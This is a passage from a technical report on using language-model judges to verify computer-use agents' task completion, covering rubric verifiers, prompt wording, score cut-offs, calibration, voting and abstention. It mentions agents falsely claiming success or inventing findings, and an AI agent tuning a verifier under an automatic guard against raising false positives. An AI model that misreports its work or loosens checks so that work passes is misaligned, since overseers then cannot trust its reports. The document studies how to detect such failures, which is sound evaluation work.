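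When the small model Qwen3-VL-8B judged runs state by state, it accepted 43% of the failures, compared with 9% when it judged from the last two screenshots. GPT-5 was stricter state by state, accepting 1% of the failures and 10% of the successes, compared with 7% and 60% from the last two screenshots. Each extra state probably gives a lenient model another chance to accept the run, while a strict model rarely finds one state that proves the whole task was completed. GPT-5's precision was nearly the same in both designs (89.3% and 89.7%), so precision alone would not show that the state-by-state design rejected 90% of the successes.

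Li and colleagues' own system breaks an attempt into milestones and checks each against the screenshots before and after the step. Another model then checks for missing milestones and criteria that are too easy to meet. Averaged over eight models, the system had about 91% precision and 70% recall, compared with 86% and 57% for the last-two-screenshots design. Some of the recall gain may come from GPT-5-mini, which lowered the simpler design's average by accepting only 3% of successes.

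*VeriCUA* tested a reduced version of the system and got weaker results. Even with the original number of milestones and screenshots, this version had a mean balanced accuracy of 75.9%, slightly below the 76.8% of CUAJudge, which makes a single call. The reduced version still used two calls instead of exchanges between several models, which may have removed part of what made the original work. Each paper also reports its own system as the best.

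### Writing the criteria first

The Universal Verifier first has a model write a list of criteria from the user's request alone, so that the agent's attempt doesn't influence them. Each criterion is worth points, and a second model call checks whether any of them depend on one another. Some criteria are conditional. If a user asks what a window seat costs on a direct flight, the criterion about the price counts only if a direct flight exists.

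The verifier then scores the attempt from the text record of the agent's actions alone. It rates each screenshot for relevance to every criterion and keeps the few highest-rated ones for each, preferring later screenshots when ratings tie. A model extracts what these screenshots show about the criterion, and the verifier scores every criterion again. If a screenshot contradicts the agent's account, the verifier goes by the screenshot. If a claim earns points from the text but loses them once the screenshots are included, the agent may have invented it or misread what was on the screen. An attempt with 47 screenshots and three criteria takes about 65 model calls.

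The rules for this second scoring guard against both errors. In one of Rosset and colleagues' examples, the user wants the highest-ranked hockey team in a conference, and the agent checks only one of its two divisions. The attempt fails because the agent never saw the evidence it needed. But if an agent looks through all of a business's pages, finds no way to book and reports that online booking isn't available, the verifier accepts the answer.

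The verifier then searches for unrequested side effects and finally gives separate results for how well the agent worked and whether the user got what they wanted. The two results often differ. On Online-Mind2Web, 64.9% of a GPT-5 agent's attempts earned at least 80% of the points for execution, but only 48.6% passed on outcome. Across three benchmarks and two agents, the gap ranged from 8 to 24 percentage points. A judge whose instructions don't separate the two questions could easily count many of the attempts in that gap as successes.

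Rosset and colleagues attribute about half of the verifier's gains in kappa during development to better criteria, though they call the evidence for this anecdotal. Their formal ablations change the model instead of removing steps. In one, each model writes and scores its own criteria, and in the other, every model scores the criteria that GPT-5.2 wrote.

| Model | Own criteria: failures accepted | Own criteria: successes refused | J | GPT-5.2's criteria: failures accepted | GPT-5.2's criteria: successes refused | J |
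|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36% | 12% | 0.52 | 34% | 14% | 0.52 |
| o4-mini | 15% | 25% | 0.60 | 7% | 25% | 0.68 |
| o3 | 7% | 20% | 0.73 | 7% | 20% | 0.73 |
| GPT-5 | 5% | 21% | 0.74 | 3% | 24% | 0.73 |
| GPT-5.1 | 17% | 15% | 0.68 | 12% | 14% | 0.74 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 28% | 0.72 | 0% | 28% | 0.72 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7% | 21% | 0.72 | 3% | 26% | 0.71 |

When the criteria are the same, the five strongest models have nearly equal J values, from 0.71 to 0.74, but they differ in strictness, so choosing between them is mostly a choice between more false successes and more false failures. GPT-5.1 accepts about 7 of the 59 failures and rejects about 11 of the 81 successes. GPT-5.2 accepts none of the failures but rejects about 23 of the successes.

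With better criteria, o4-mini accepted about four failures instead of nine, without rejecting any more successes. The criteria made no real difference to GPT-4o, so its main weakness must be in scoring.

Two of these models also ran the older judges, so the same data allow a fairer test of the verifier's design. The Universal Verifier made fewer errors of both kinds than the WebVoyager judge when both ran on GPT-4o, and than WebJudge when both ran on o4-mini. A change in strictness can't explain a drop in both kinds of error. The size of the gain is less certain, because Rosset and colleagues developed the verifier on these same attempts.

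Andrade and colleagues found independent support for writing the criteria first, using a much simpler method. Their judge sees the request and the initial screenshot and describes what a good attempt would involve before it reads the attempt and gives a verdict. The share of failures the judge caught rose by 8 to 25 percentage points in all 14 configurations. Recall fell by 1 to 6 points in 13 of them and rose in the other. J rose by 0.06 to 0.21 in every configuration. The model did worse when it had to produce the description and the verdict in one step, because it tended to fit the description to the attempt. Rosset and colleagues had seen the same problem in early versions of their verifier.

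Some of the lost recall reflects the two-step judge's stricter standard for success than that of VisualWebArena's script. If a user asks for the cheapest product of some kind, and the agent searches for it and buys the first result, the script may pass the attempt. The judge rejects it because the agent never checked that the item was the cheapest. When the script passes the attempt, that rejection counts as a false failure, though many users would want the agent to check.

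### Strict and lenient wording

Few controlled tests compare strict and lenient wording for judges of agent attempts. Most comparisons change the structure of the prompt rather than how demanding its language is. Andrade and colleagues come closest, testing several versions of the instructions on one judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Instructions | VisualWebArena: failures accepted | VisualWebArena: successes refused | J | OSWorld: failures accepted | OSWorld: successes refused | J |
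|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success or failure | 64% | 10% | 0.26 | 39% | 1% | 0.60 |
| Success, partial success or failure | 53% | 10% | 0.37 | 37% | 3% | 0.60 |
| Benchmark-specific criteria | 47% | 17% | 0.36 | – | – | – |
| Three labels, extended reasoning | 45% | 10% | 0.45 | 27% | 5% | 0.68 |
| Three labels, two steps | 29% | 16% | 0.55 | 19% | 8% | 0.73 |

The "partial success" label counts as a failure in the scoring. On VisualWebArena, offering it reduced false successes by 11 points without lowering recall, perhaps because it gave the judge a way to credit good work without passing the attempt. On OSWorld it made almost no difference. Compared with the three-label prompt, the benchmark-specific criteria, which follow Pan and colleagues' judge, seem to reduce one kind of error while increasing the other. But that judge used only two labels, and the criteria clearly beat the two-label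 prompt, so they may have improved accuracy as well as shifting the balance of errors.

Rewording the judge's instructions alone did little to reduce its leniency. Andrade and colleagues tried 28 scoring templates, some with rephrased labels or criteria in random order, and the judge remained lenient on average.

*VeriCUA*'s prompts target both kinds of error. To reduce false successes, they tell the model to read requests strictly, so that "take one video" means exactly one new video. They also forbid it from adding settings the user never mentioned, which is meant to reduce false failures. The paper's ablations don't test the two instructions separately.

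Rosset and colleagues had an AI agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, edit the Universal Verifier's prompts and code to try to raise kappa on the 140 in-house attempts. The system automatically undid any change that raised the false positive rate, so the agent could not improve recall by accepting more false successes. The agent levelled off at a kappa of about 0.55 when it started from blank prompts, below the roughly 0.70 that the human expert had reached. It found further gains when it started from the expert's best version.

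In that second search, the agent tested ten edits and kept four. One was an instruction to write criteria about exactly what the user had asked, which corrected some false successes. For example, a count of remote job postings wouldn't answer a question about how many people work remotely. The most effective edit added the attempt's criteria score to the prompt for the final verdict. If the attempt had earned at least 95% of the points, the verifier had to name a specific, critical problem before failing it. Rosset and colleagues also found that a concrete test, such as whether the user would call the output useful, worked better than a general instruction to be reasonable about minor issues.

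However, the evidence for any single edit is weak. After the agent adopted the criteria-score edit, a run with no further changes gave a kappa of only 0.64, and the agent described the earlier result in its log as lucky. It then retried an edit it had rejected for lowering kappa, and this time kept it.

The limit on false positives was just as sensitive to chance. It also applied to the execution scores, and the agent dropped two edits because the false positive rate on those scores was 5.88%. That rate fits 2 false successes among 34 failures, while the rate published for the verifier on GPT-5.2 fits 1 among 34, so a single extra false success was apparently enough to reject an edit.

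## Setting a confidence threshold

A developer who rewrites a judge's instructions can't predict how far the balance of errors will shift. If the judge gives each attempt a score, the developer can control the balance more directly by setting a cut-off, the minimum score for acceptance. Raising the cut-off can only remove attempts from the accepted group, so it never adds false successes or removes false failures.

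### Where the score comes from

Some judges output a probability. Advani asked each judge for a verdict and a confidence between 0 and 1, then merged the two into one scale where 1 means certainly completed. "Completed" with confidence 0.9 becomes 0.9, and "not completed" with confidence 0.9 becomes 0.1.

A developer can also read the probability directly from the model. Before a language model writes a word, it computes a probability for every word it could write next. If the prompt ends by asking whether the agent finished, the score is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". *Decision models*, which the company TypeSafe introduced in September 2026 with one called Jev, return such probabilities for fixed questions and write no text. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) compares 14 decision models with four ordinary language models as judges.

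Ratings offer fewer possible thresholds. The NNetNav judge rates an attempt from 1 to 5, and Lù and colleagues counted a 4 or 5 as success in their tests. A developer who found this too lenient could only raise the cut-off to 5. Coarse scales also produce many ties. When Subramanian had language models rate 16 answers to the same question from 1 to 6, between 10 and 15 of the answers typically shared the top rating, compared with two to four on a scale from 1 to 100.

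The Universal Verifier's criteria give a fourth kind of score, the points earned divided by the points available. In CUAVerifierBench, Rosset and colleagues use a threshold of 0.8 to convert this score into a yes-or-no label for the agent's execution, not the outcome. In the window-seat price example, the agent earned 10 of 13 points, or 0.77, and one more point would have put it above the threshold.

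Human scores have the same problem near the threshold. Two annotators' scores for the same attempt differed by 0.21 on average and had a correlation of 0.62. Converting those scores to yes or no at a threshold of 0.8 gave a kappa of only 0.36, compared with 0.45 when the annotators answered yes or no directly.

A share of points also isn't a probability of success. An agent that gets four of five equally weighted steps right but never buys the product scores 0.8, even though it certainly hasn't completed a purchase.

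### How the errors move with the cut-off

Suppose the judge in the running example rates the 1,000 attempts from 1 to 5. The last three columns describe a cut-off at each rating, which accepts attempts with that rating or higher.

| Rating | True successes | True failures | Share successful at this rating | Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60 | 17 | 78% | 40% | 2% | 78% |
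| 4 | 45 | 68 | 40% | 70% | 10% | 55% |
| 3 | 15 | 85 | 15% | 80% | 20% | 41% |
| 2 | 24 | 255 | 9% | 96% | 50% | 25% |
| 1 | 6 | 425 | 1% | 100% | 100% | 15% |

A cut-off at 3 gives the judge its familiar error rates.

The ROC curve through these pairs of recall and false positive rate starts at the bottom left, where the judge accepts nothing. It climbs steeply to 40% recall at a 2% false positive rate, then flattens as each further step adds fewer successes and more failures. It ends at the top right, where the judge accepts everything. The area under the curve is about 0.88.

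A judge that scores at random has a diagonal ROC curve, because every cut-off accepts the same share of successes as of failures. The judges that Advani tested on false claims of success have curves close to that diagonal, so no cut-off could have made them reliable.

### The cheapest cut-off

The best point on the curve depends on what each error costs. Write c_FS for the cost of a false success, c_FF for the cost of a false failure, and p for the probability that the attempt succeeded. Accepting it is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × c_FS. Refusing it is a mistake with probability p, at an expected cost of p × c_FF. Accepting is at least as cheap when (1 − p) × c_FS ≤ p × c_FF, which rearranges to

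p ≥ c_FS / (c_FS + c_FF).

With equal costs the cut-off is 0.5. If a false success costs four times as much as a false failure, as it might when the judge selects training examples, the cut-off is 4 / 5, or 0.8. If a false failure costs four times as much, it is 0.2. (The rule assumes that correct verdicts cost nothing and that every error of one kind costs the same.)

If false successes and false failures are equally bad, the best cut-off for the judge in the table is to accept only attempts rated 5, since most attempts at every lower rating failed. That cut-off makes 107 errors, compared with 130 for a cut-off at 4 and 200 for a cut-off at 3. If false successes are four times as bad, even a rating of 5 is too low to accept, because only 78% of those attempts succeeded and the threshold is 80%. Accepting them gives a weighted error total of 158 (17 × 4 + 90), while rejecting every attempt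 gives 150. A developer would then need a better judge, or a scale that separates the most likely successes from the other attempts now rated 5.

The rule needs a *calibrated* score, meaning that about 80% of the attempts that score 0.8 succeeded. Researchers usually measure this with the expected calibration error. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) applies it to agents' confidence in their own success. It sorts the scores into ten bins of equal width, finds the gap in each bin between the average score and the share of attempts that succeeded, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more attempts. A judge that gave every attempt in the running example a score of 0.15 would have a calibration error of zero, but it would be useless because its scores wouldn't distinguish successes from failures.

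The Brier score is the average squared difference between a judge's score and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). It also rewards a judge for telling successful attempts from failed ones, so it can rank judges differently than calibration error does. On nearly identical sets of about 4,850 comparisons between chatbot answers, Subramanian found that Jev had a lower calibration error than GPT-5.6 without reasoning (0.019 against 0.075) but a worse Brier score (0.119 against 0.103). These results don't show how well either model's probabilities are calibrated on agents' attempts.

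Assuming calibration without checking it is risky. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) includes a baseline that takes GPT-4's confidence at face value. To reach 90% agreement with people, for example, it keeps only verdicts with at least 0.9 confidence. On two of four datasets, the baseline missed the target agreement in every run, and on the other two it reached the target in at most 36% of runs.

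A developer with labelled attempts can count successes and failures instead of using probabilities. Lowering the cut-off by one step is worthwhile if the number of additional successes it accepts, multiplied by c_FF, exceeds the number of additional failures it accepts, multiplied by c_FS. This also works for ratings and rubric points, provided the labelled attempts have the same mix of successes and failures as the attempts the judge will grade.

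### When the base rate changes

A calibrated score stops being calibrated when the base rate changes. Suppose a developer calibrates a judge on a set where half the attempts succeeded, and the judge then gives a new attempt a score of 0.70. That score implies odds of success (successes divided by failures) of 0.70 / 0.30, or 2.33. The odds in the balanced set were 1 before looking at the score, so a score of 0.70 is 2.33 times as common among successes as among failures.

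On a benchmark where 15% of attempts succeed, the odds of success before looking at the score are 0.15 / 0.85, or 0.176. The score still multiplies these odds by 2.33, which gives 0.41. The probability of success is then 0.41 / 1.41, or about 0.29. An attempt that looked like a probable success is now a probable failure, even though its score is the same.

For an old base rate b₁ and a new one b₂, the general rule is

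new odds = old odds × [b₂ / (1 − b₂)] / [b₁ / (1 − b₁)].

A developer can either adjust every score this way or move the cut-off. At the new base rate, a true probability of 0.5 corresponds to a score of 0.85 on the balanced scale, and a true probability of 0.8 to a score of 0.96.

The meaning of each rating in the table also changes with the base rate. If half the attempts had succeeded, 79% of those rated 4 would have been successes, and a cut-off at 4 would have had a precision of 88%. At the running example's base rate, these figures are 40% and 55%. Calibration error depends on the mix of attempts too. In *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026), which tests how well judges detect faults planted in customer-service attempts, 300 of the 400 attempts are faulty. Mohammadi warns against expecting the same calibration errors and Brier scores in deployment.

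This adjustment assumes that only the proportions of successes and failures have changed, and that the judge scores each as it did before. That is reasonable if the new set contains more failures of the same kind, but doubtful for a new kind of task or for a new agent, whose failures may look more finished. For example, the GPT-4o judge was much stricter on WorkArena++ than on VisualWebArena, and a correction for the base rate can't account for that difference.

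### One cut-off for 18 judges

Subramanian shows how much can be missed when all judges share a cut-off. All 18 models judged 292 attempts from AgentRewardBench, made up of 92 successes and 200 failures, and each accepted an attempt if it gave a success probability of at least 0.5. The published precision and recall are exact enough to calculate how many errors each model made on the successes and on the failures.

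| Judge | Precision | Recall | False successes | False failures | Area under the ROC curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kev-4B (decision model) | 65.3% | 88.0% | 43 | 11 | 0.887 |
| pplx-decider 1.2 (decision model) | 77.4% | 70.7% | 19 | 27 | 0.921 |
| Jev 1.14 (decision model) | 87.5% | 53.3% | 7 | 43 | 0.895 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 88.9% | 34.8% | 4 | 60 | 0.874 |
| GPT-5.6, no reasoning | 77.3% | 63.0% | 17 | 34 | 0.907 |
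| GPT-5.6, with reasoning | 81.1% | 65.2% | 14 | 32 | 0.918 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, with reasoning | 89.3% | 54.3% | 6 | 42 | 0.933 |

All of these judges except Haiku made between 46 and 54 errors, but the mix of false successes and false failures varied widely. The four ordinary language models were strict, with precision of 77% to 89% and recall of 35% to 65%. Kev-4B, a small open model, was lenient and had the highest F1 of all 18 judges (75.0%, against 67.6% for Opus).

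Kev-4B's F1 depends on where a threshold of 0.5 happens to fall on its precision-recall curve. When Subramanian raised Kev-4B's threshold to match the precision of GPT-5.6 with reasoning, its recall dropped from 88.0% to 29.3%. It then accepted 27 successes and 6 failures, while Opus at 0.5 accepted 50 successes and 6 failures. Opus is therefore the better choice for a developer who needs few false successes, despite its lower F1.

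Jev has the opposite problem. Its ROC area of 0.895 shows that it usually ranked successes above failures, yet at a cut-off of 0.5 it rejected 43 of the 92 successes. The area implies that those 43 scored higher than about 80% of the failures on average, so the cut-off excluded many successes that Jev had ranked well. If its scores for successes and for failures each follow a bell curve, a cut-off that accepted 10% of the failures would accept about 70% of the successes. This is an estimate, because the published figures give only one point on Jev's ROC curve.

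The lower cut-off would pass about 16 more successful runs and 13 more failed ones. This is a small gain if false successes and false failures are equally bad, but if a false success is four times as bad, the current cut-off is better for Jev.

A cut-off of 0.5 works especially badly for rare events. Subramanian also asked the judges about unintended side effects, which occurred in 19 of the attempts. Kev-4B never gave a probability above 0.425, so at 0.5 it reported no side effects. Its ranking was also weak, with an area of 0.617.

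The four ordinary language models had higher precision and lower recall than the judges that Lù and colleagues tested in 2025, but the tests differ too much to show that judges have since become much stricter. Subramanian used a smaller sample, from three of the five benchmarks. It contained only 92 successes, so the 95% interval for Jev's recall runs from about 43% to 63%. Subramanian's judges also saw no screenshots, even for VisualWebArena's image-based tasks, and received at most 400 characters of the agent's reasoning per step and 12,000 characters of the final page. A judge that can't see the proof of success may well mark the attempt as a failure, so the shortened record could account for some of the low recall.

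### Choosing a cut-off with few successes

A developer who tries many cut-offs on a labelled set and keeps the best will partly fit the cut-off to quirks of that set. The usual protection is to choose the cut-off on one part of the labelled attempts, fix it, and measure the error rates on the rest. All attempts at one task belong on the same side of the split, because they share wording, pages and pitfalls. Lù and colleagues split AgentRewardBench this way, with 51 tasks for development and 300 for testing. For the same reason, *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* computes its intervals for live runs by resampling whole tasks.

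A hard benchmark produces few successes for setting and testing a cut-off. At a base rate of 15%, 200 labelled attempts contain about 30 successes, and an even split leaves 15 for choosing the cut-off and 15 for testing it. If the judge accepts 12 of the 15 test successes, its recall is 80%, with a confidence interval from about 55% to 93%. At a base rate of 5%, each half would have only five successes. Cross-validation makes better use of a small number of successes. The developer chooses the cut-off on four-fifths of the tasks, tests it on the remaining fifth, and repeats the process with a different fifth until every task has been used for testing.

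Subramanian ran into this problem when setting a confidence threshold below which a stronger judge would take over. On one chatbot benchmark, the 78 items used to set the threshold happened to be easier than the rest. The two judges together were supposed to come within one point of the stronger judge's accuracy, but they fell 17 points short. Subramanian concludes that a developer needs a few hundred labelled items from the same source as the cases the judge will handle.

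Low false positive rates are hard to establish for a similar reason. One of Mohammadi's judges raised no false alarms on 100 fault-free attempts, but its underlying false alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6%. If 5% of attempts were faulty, its precision (the share of flagged attempts that are actually faulty) could be anywhere from 55% to 100%. The same arithmetic applies to a completion judge that accepts none of 100 labelled failures on a benchmark where 5% of attempts succeed.

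A developer can require evidence that a cut-off meets a stated error limit, rather than choosing the one that looks best. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) does this for judges of written answers. It uses human labels to find a cut-off that keeps the error rate among the verdicts given below the chosen limit with, for instance, 95% confidence. To be 95% confident that at least 90% of accepted attempts are real successes, a developer needs 29 accepted attempts with no errors, or 46 with one. If the cut-off accepts one attempt in ten, getting 29 acceptances takes about 290 labelled attempts. These numbers apply to a cut-off fixed in advance. A developer comparing several cut-offs can test them from strictest to loosest and stop at the first one that fails.

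When labels are scarce, fitting a smooth curve is often safer than searching directly for the best cut-off. A direct search depends heavily on the few attempts that score near the cut-off, whereas logistic regression can use every labelled attempt to fit just two numbers, which convert scores to probabilities. The developer can then adjust these probabilities for the base rate and apply the cost rule.

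An attempt that scores near the threshold can also get a different verdict when the judge runs again. Subramanian sent 50 requests twice to each of five decision models. One model returned the same probabilities both times, while the other four gave probabilities that changed by 0.01 to 0.04 on average and by as much as 0.11. A threshold set to three decimal places is therefore more precise than most of the scores it is applied to.

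## Combining several verdicts and allowing abstention

Besides setting a cut-off for a single judge, developers can collect several verdicts on each attempt and combine them, or let a judge leave an attempt undecided. How much voting helps depends largely on whether the verdicts are wrong about the same attempts.

### Three judges with independent errors

Suppose three judges each accept 85% of successes and 20% of failures. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so one judge's mistake about an attempt doesn't make the others more likely to get it wrong. If each judge accepts an attempt with probability p, then

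- all three accept it with probability p³
- at least two accept it with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p)
- at least one accepts it with probability 1 − (1 − p)³.

Setting p to 0.85 gives each rule's recall, and setting it to 0.20 gives its false positive rate. The next table applies the rules to the running example's 150 successes and 850 failures.

| Votes needed to accept | Recall | False positive rate | Successes accepted | Failures accepted | Precision |
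|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge alone | 85% | 20% | 128 | 170 | 43% |
| At least one of three | 99.7% | 49% | 149 | 415 | 26% |
| Majority | 94% | 10% | 141 | 88 | 61% |
| All three | 61% | 0.8% | 92 | 7 | 93% |

The majority vote makes fewer false successes and fewer false failures than one judge, whereas moving a cut-off can never reduce both. It works only because each judge is usually right about both failures and successes. If each judge accepted 60% of failures, as the WebVoyager judge running on GPT-4o did on the Browserbase attempts, a majority of three would accept 65%.

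### When the judges share their mistakes

Now suppose that all three judges return the same verdict on half of the attempts, as if one judge had decided for them, and err independently on the other half. Each judge still accepts 85% of successes and 20% of failures. A unanimous vote then has a recall of 0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.61 = 0.73 and a false positive rate of 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.008 = 0.10.

| Votes needed to accept | Recall | False positive rate | Precision in the running example |
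|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of three | 92% | 34% | 32% |
| Majority | 89% | 15% | 51% |
| All three | 73% | 10% | 55% |

The unanimous vote now accepts 88 failures instead of 7, and 85 of them come from the attempts on which the judges' verdicts are perfectly correlated. Adding judges wouldn't help, because a unanimous vote of ten would still accept 10% of failures and its recall would drop to 52%.

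Repeated runs of one model tend to make the same mistakes, as the WebVoyager judge's did, so taking a vote among them mainly helps on attempts where the verdict changes from run to run.

Using different models helps less than one might expect. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had judges choose the better of two chatbot answers and measured how strongly their errors were correlated. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information as

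n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had a correlation of 0.56 on one benchmark, slightly higher than the 0.5 in the invented example, so the three were worth about 1.4 independent judges. They averaged 92% accuracy, and their majority vote reached 93.3%. On a second dataset, their majority vote was less accurate (68%) than the average judge (71%).

Errors by strong models from different companies were about as correlated (0.42) as errors among three Gemini models (0.40). The correlation between a strong model's errors and a small open model's was only 0.07. But the small models made many more errors, and a panel of six strong and five small models was right on 91.5% of the first benchmark, less often than the three strong models alone.

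Overlapping errors also affect significance tests. Hossain and colleagues used ten judges to compare two sets of answers. In up to 28% of their comparisons, the difference was significant when every vote counted as a separate observation but not when each pair of answers counted once. None of these experiments involved agents' attempts, where judges' errors may overlap to a different degree.

### Votes on agents' attempts

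*CUARewardBench* tests voting on its 139 successful and 133 failed desktop attempts. Its best-known method combines three judges and gives a verdict only if they all agree. Two judges use the model GLM-4.5V, one with a strict prompt and the other with a more lenient prompt from *ZeroGUI* (Yang, Su and colleagues, 2025). The third uses Qwen2.5-VL-32B with the strict prompt. The published rates are exact enough to recover the counts.

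| Judge or rule | Successes accepted | Failures accepted | Successes refused | Failures refused | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM, strict prompt | 107 | 22 | 32 | 111 | 0 |
| GLM, lenient prompt | 129 | 39 | 10 | 94 | 0 |
| Qwen, strict prompt | 96 | 24 | 43 | 109 | 0 |
| Majority of these three | 120 | 27 | 19 | 106 | 0 |
| These three unanimous | 79 | 9 | 6 | 84 | 94 |
| Two runs of GLM, strict, unanimous | 91 | 17 | 22 | 102 | 40 |
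| GLM and Qwen, strict, unanimous | 82 | 9 | 18 | 96 | 67 |

The unanimous rule has a precision of 89.8% and a negative predictive value of 93.3%, the highest combination in the paper, but it leaves more than a third of the attempts undecided. The paper reports the rule's specificity as 63.2%, counting undecided failures as missed. The false positive rate is therefore 9 out of 133, or 6.8%, rather than the 36.8% obtained by subtracting specificity from one.

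All three judges accepted the same nine failures. If they had erred independently, they would all have accepted about one. The majority vote graded 226 attempts correctly, only slightly more than the 223 for GLM alone with the lenient prompt.

If errors were independent, either pair would jointly accept about four failures. The two runs of GLM jointly accepted 17 and the two different models accepted 9, so adding a second model removed more false successes than running GLM again. It also rejected more true successes, as the two different models jointly accepted 82 and the two GLM runs accepted 91.

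Adding GLM with the lenient prompt to the two-model pair removed none of the nine remaining false successes. But it reduced false failures from 18 to 6, because GLM often disagreed when both strict judges marked a finished task as failed. A lenient judge can therefore help a unanimous vote avoid false failures.

*CUARewardBench* didn't test its method in training, but Yang and colleagues used a similar vote to train agents. Qwen2.5-VL-32B examined every screenshot of an attempt four times, and the agent earned the reward only if all four verdicts were "success". On human-labelled attempts, precision rose from 53.7% with a single query to 61.5% with the vote, while recall fell from 61.7% to 51.1%. These rates imply that the vote removed about 40% of the false successes and 17% of the true ones. If the four verdicts had been independent, recall would have fallen to about 14%, so the verdicts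 were usually the same. The agent trained with the vote completed 27.2% of its test tasks, and the one trained on single verdicts completed 25.6%.

To reduce variation, Rosset and colleagues' Universal Verifier can run its last scoring steps several times in parallel, then take the median score for the agent's execution and the majority verdict for the outcome. All of these runs use the same list of criteria and the same screenshots, so voting can even out differences in how the model weighs the evidence, but it can't remove an invented requirement or restore a screenshot that the earlier steps left out.

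### Giving a minority a veto

When most judges are too lenient, a developer can let a few of them block acceptance. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 14 language models that judged feedback on students' Python programs. Most of the models accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but also more than 75% of the invalid feedback. A majority vote rejected only 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Letting any four judges veto acceptance raised this to 30.9%, and the panel still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback.

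The veto helped, but the panel still accepted 69% of the invalid feedback, because often fewer than four judges objected. Jain and colleagues chose the threshold of four using human labels, so a developer would need labelled attempts to set a veto for agents. The best threshold may be different for agents, because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, whereas most attempts on a hard benchmark fail.

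About 10% of the judges' outputs lacked a usable label, often because of formatting errors. A missing verdict counts as a rejection under a rule that requires a certain number of acceptances, but as no objection under a veto rule. The veto's results barely changed when Jain and colleagues repaired most of the missing labels. On a hard benchmark, though, ignoring missing verdicts could lead the veto rule to accept more failures.

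### When a judge may decline to decide

The verifier in *VeriCUA* checks each requirement of a task separately and abstains when it lacks evidence. One observation of lasting data, such as a saved file or a database record, is enough to confirm a requirement, while what the screen currently shows counts only as supporting evidence. The verifier rejects a requirement only after two separate checks refute it, because a single failed search may just mean that it looked in the wrong folder.

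The verifier accepts an attempt if it confirms that every mandatory requirement was met and rejects it if it finds that at least one was not. Otherwise it abstains. If a developer runs several passes, the system abstains when two passes reach opposite verdicts and otherwise keeps any verdict a pass reaches.

These rules make long tasks hard to accept, because a single unresolved requirement blocks acceptance. If the verifier independently confirmed each of five requirements 95% of the time, it would accept only 77% of successes. *VeriCUA* finds that recall falls as the number of requirements grows.

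| Environment | Share decided | Accuracy on decided | Overall accuracy | Precision | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | 82% | 95.1% | 90.5% | 90.6% | 87.9% | 7.7% |
| OSWorld | 78% | 88.7% | 79.5% | 80.3% | 71.3% | 13.9% |
| ScienceBoard | 70% | 91.6% | 86.4% | 77.4% | 60.0% | 5.4% |

(The last four columns count an abstention as "not completed". Another table in the paper gives 3 false successes among 41 failures on AndroidWorld, which is 7.3% rather than 7.7%.)

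On OSWorld, the developers counted the verifier's abstentions as refusals. The verifier accepted 114 of the 160 successes, refused 4 and abstained on 42. Of the 201 failures, it accepted 28, refused about 136 and abstained on about 37. Precision depends only on the 142 accepted attempts, so abstentions can't lower it. Recall counts all 42 abstentions on successes as misses, although the verifier wrongly refused only four. If the developers had counted abstentions as acceptances, recall would have been 97.5% and precision about 71%.

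Researchers can discard the undecided attempts when selecting training examples, but not when reporting a success rate, because on OSWorld more than half of those attempts were successes.

### Why accuracy on decided attempts can mislead

A judge can raise its accuracy on the attempts it decides by abstaining more often. In the running example, a judge that rejected 500 obvious failures and abstained on everything else would be 100% accurate on the attempts it decided, but it wouldn't find any successes.

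In *CUARewardBench*, the unanimous rule is right on 163 of the 178 attempts it decides (91.6%), while the majority vote is right on 83.1% of all 272 attempts. The two rules give the same verdict whenever the judges agree, so the difference comes entirely from the 94 attempts on which the unanimous rule abstains. The majority vote is right on 63 of those (67%). Abstaining raises the measured accuracy by excluding harder attempts, without improving any verdict.

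A fair comparison therefore scores both judges on the same attempts. The overall OSWorld figures, 79.5% for the verifier and 73.4% for the single-pass judge, at least meet that condition. The verifier's 88.7% covers only the attempts it decided, so it isn't comparable with the single-pass judge's 73.4% on every attempt. The single-pass judge might also have done better on the attempts the verifier decided.

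The same problem affects *VeriCUA*'s comparison with majority voting. The researchers chose difficult AndroidWorld episodes and ran the verifier three times on each. They compared two ways of combining the verdicts, their own rule and a majority vote that counted abstentions as refusals. Their rule wrongly refused 2 successes, while the majority vote wrongly refused about 20.

However, the published rates imply that their rule also abstained on 18 successes. Counting those as refusals, as the majority vote does, brings the rule's total to 20. The two methods also agreed with the official scripts at similar rates, 80.9% for the rule and about 80% for the majority vote. The rule's main advantage is that it marks those 18 attempts as uncertain, so someone can check them, instead of calling them failures.

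Adding a different kind of evidence helped more than repeating the same kind of pass. The three default passes relied on code and structured data. Replacing one of them with a pass that could also inspect images raised agreement from 80.9% to 84.3%, and adding it as a fourth pass instead raised agreement to 87.0%. Four passes decided 87% of the episodes, up from 78%, with no more false successes or wrong refusals.

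Agreement can also make refusals more reliable. On the attempts that Sun and colleagues collected, a quick first judgment refused 625, of which 524 had failed. A more thorough examination by the verifier confirmed 179 of these refusals, 166 of them correctly. Requiring both to agree raised the share of correct refusals from 83.8% to 92.7%, but discarded more than two-thirds of the correct refusals. That could be worthwhile for someone collecting examples of failure, but it leaves too few verdicts to grade a whole benchmark.

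### Passing uncertain attempts to a stronger judge or a person

A developer can send undecided attempts to a more expensive judge. The average cost per attempt is then the first judge's cost, plus the share of attempts sent to the second judge times that judge's cost.

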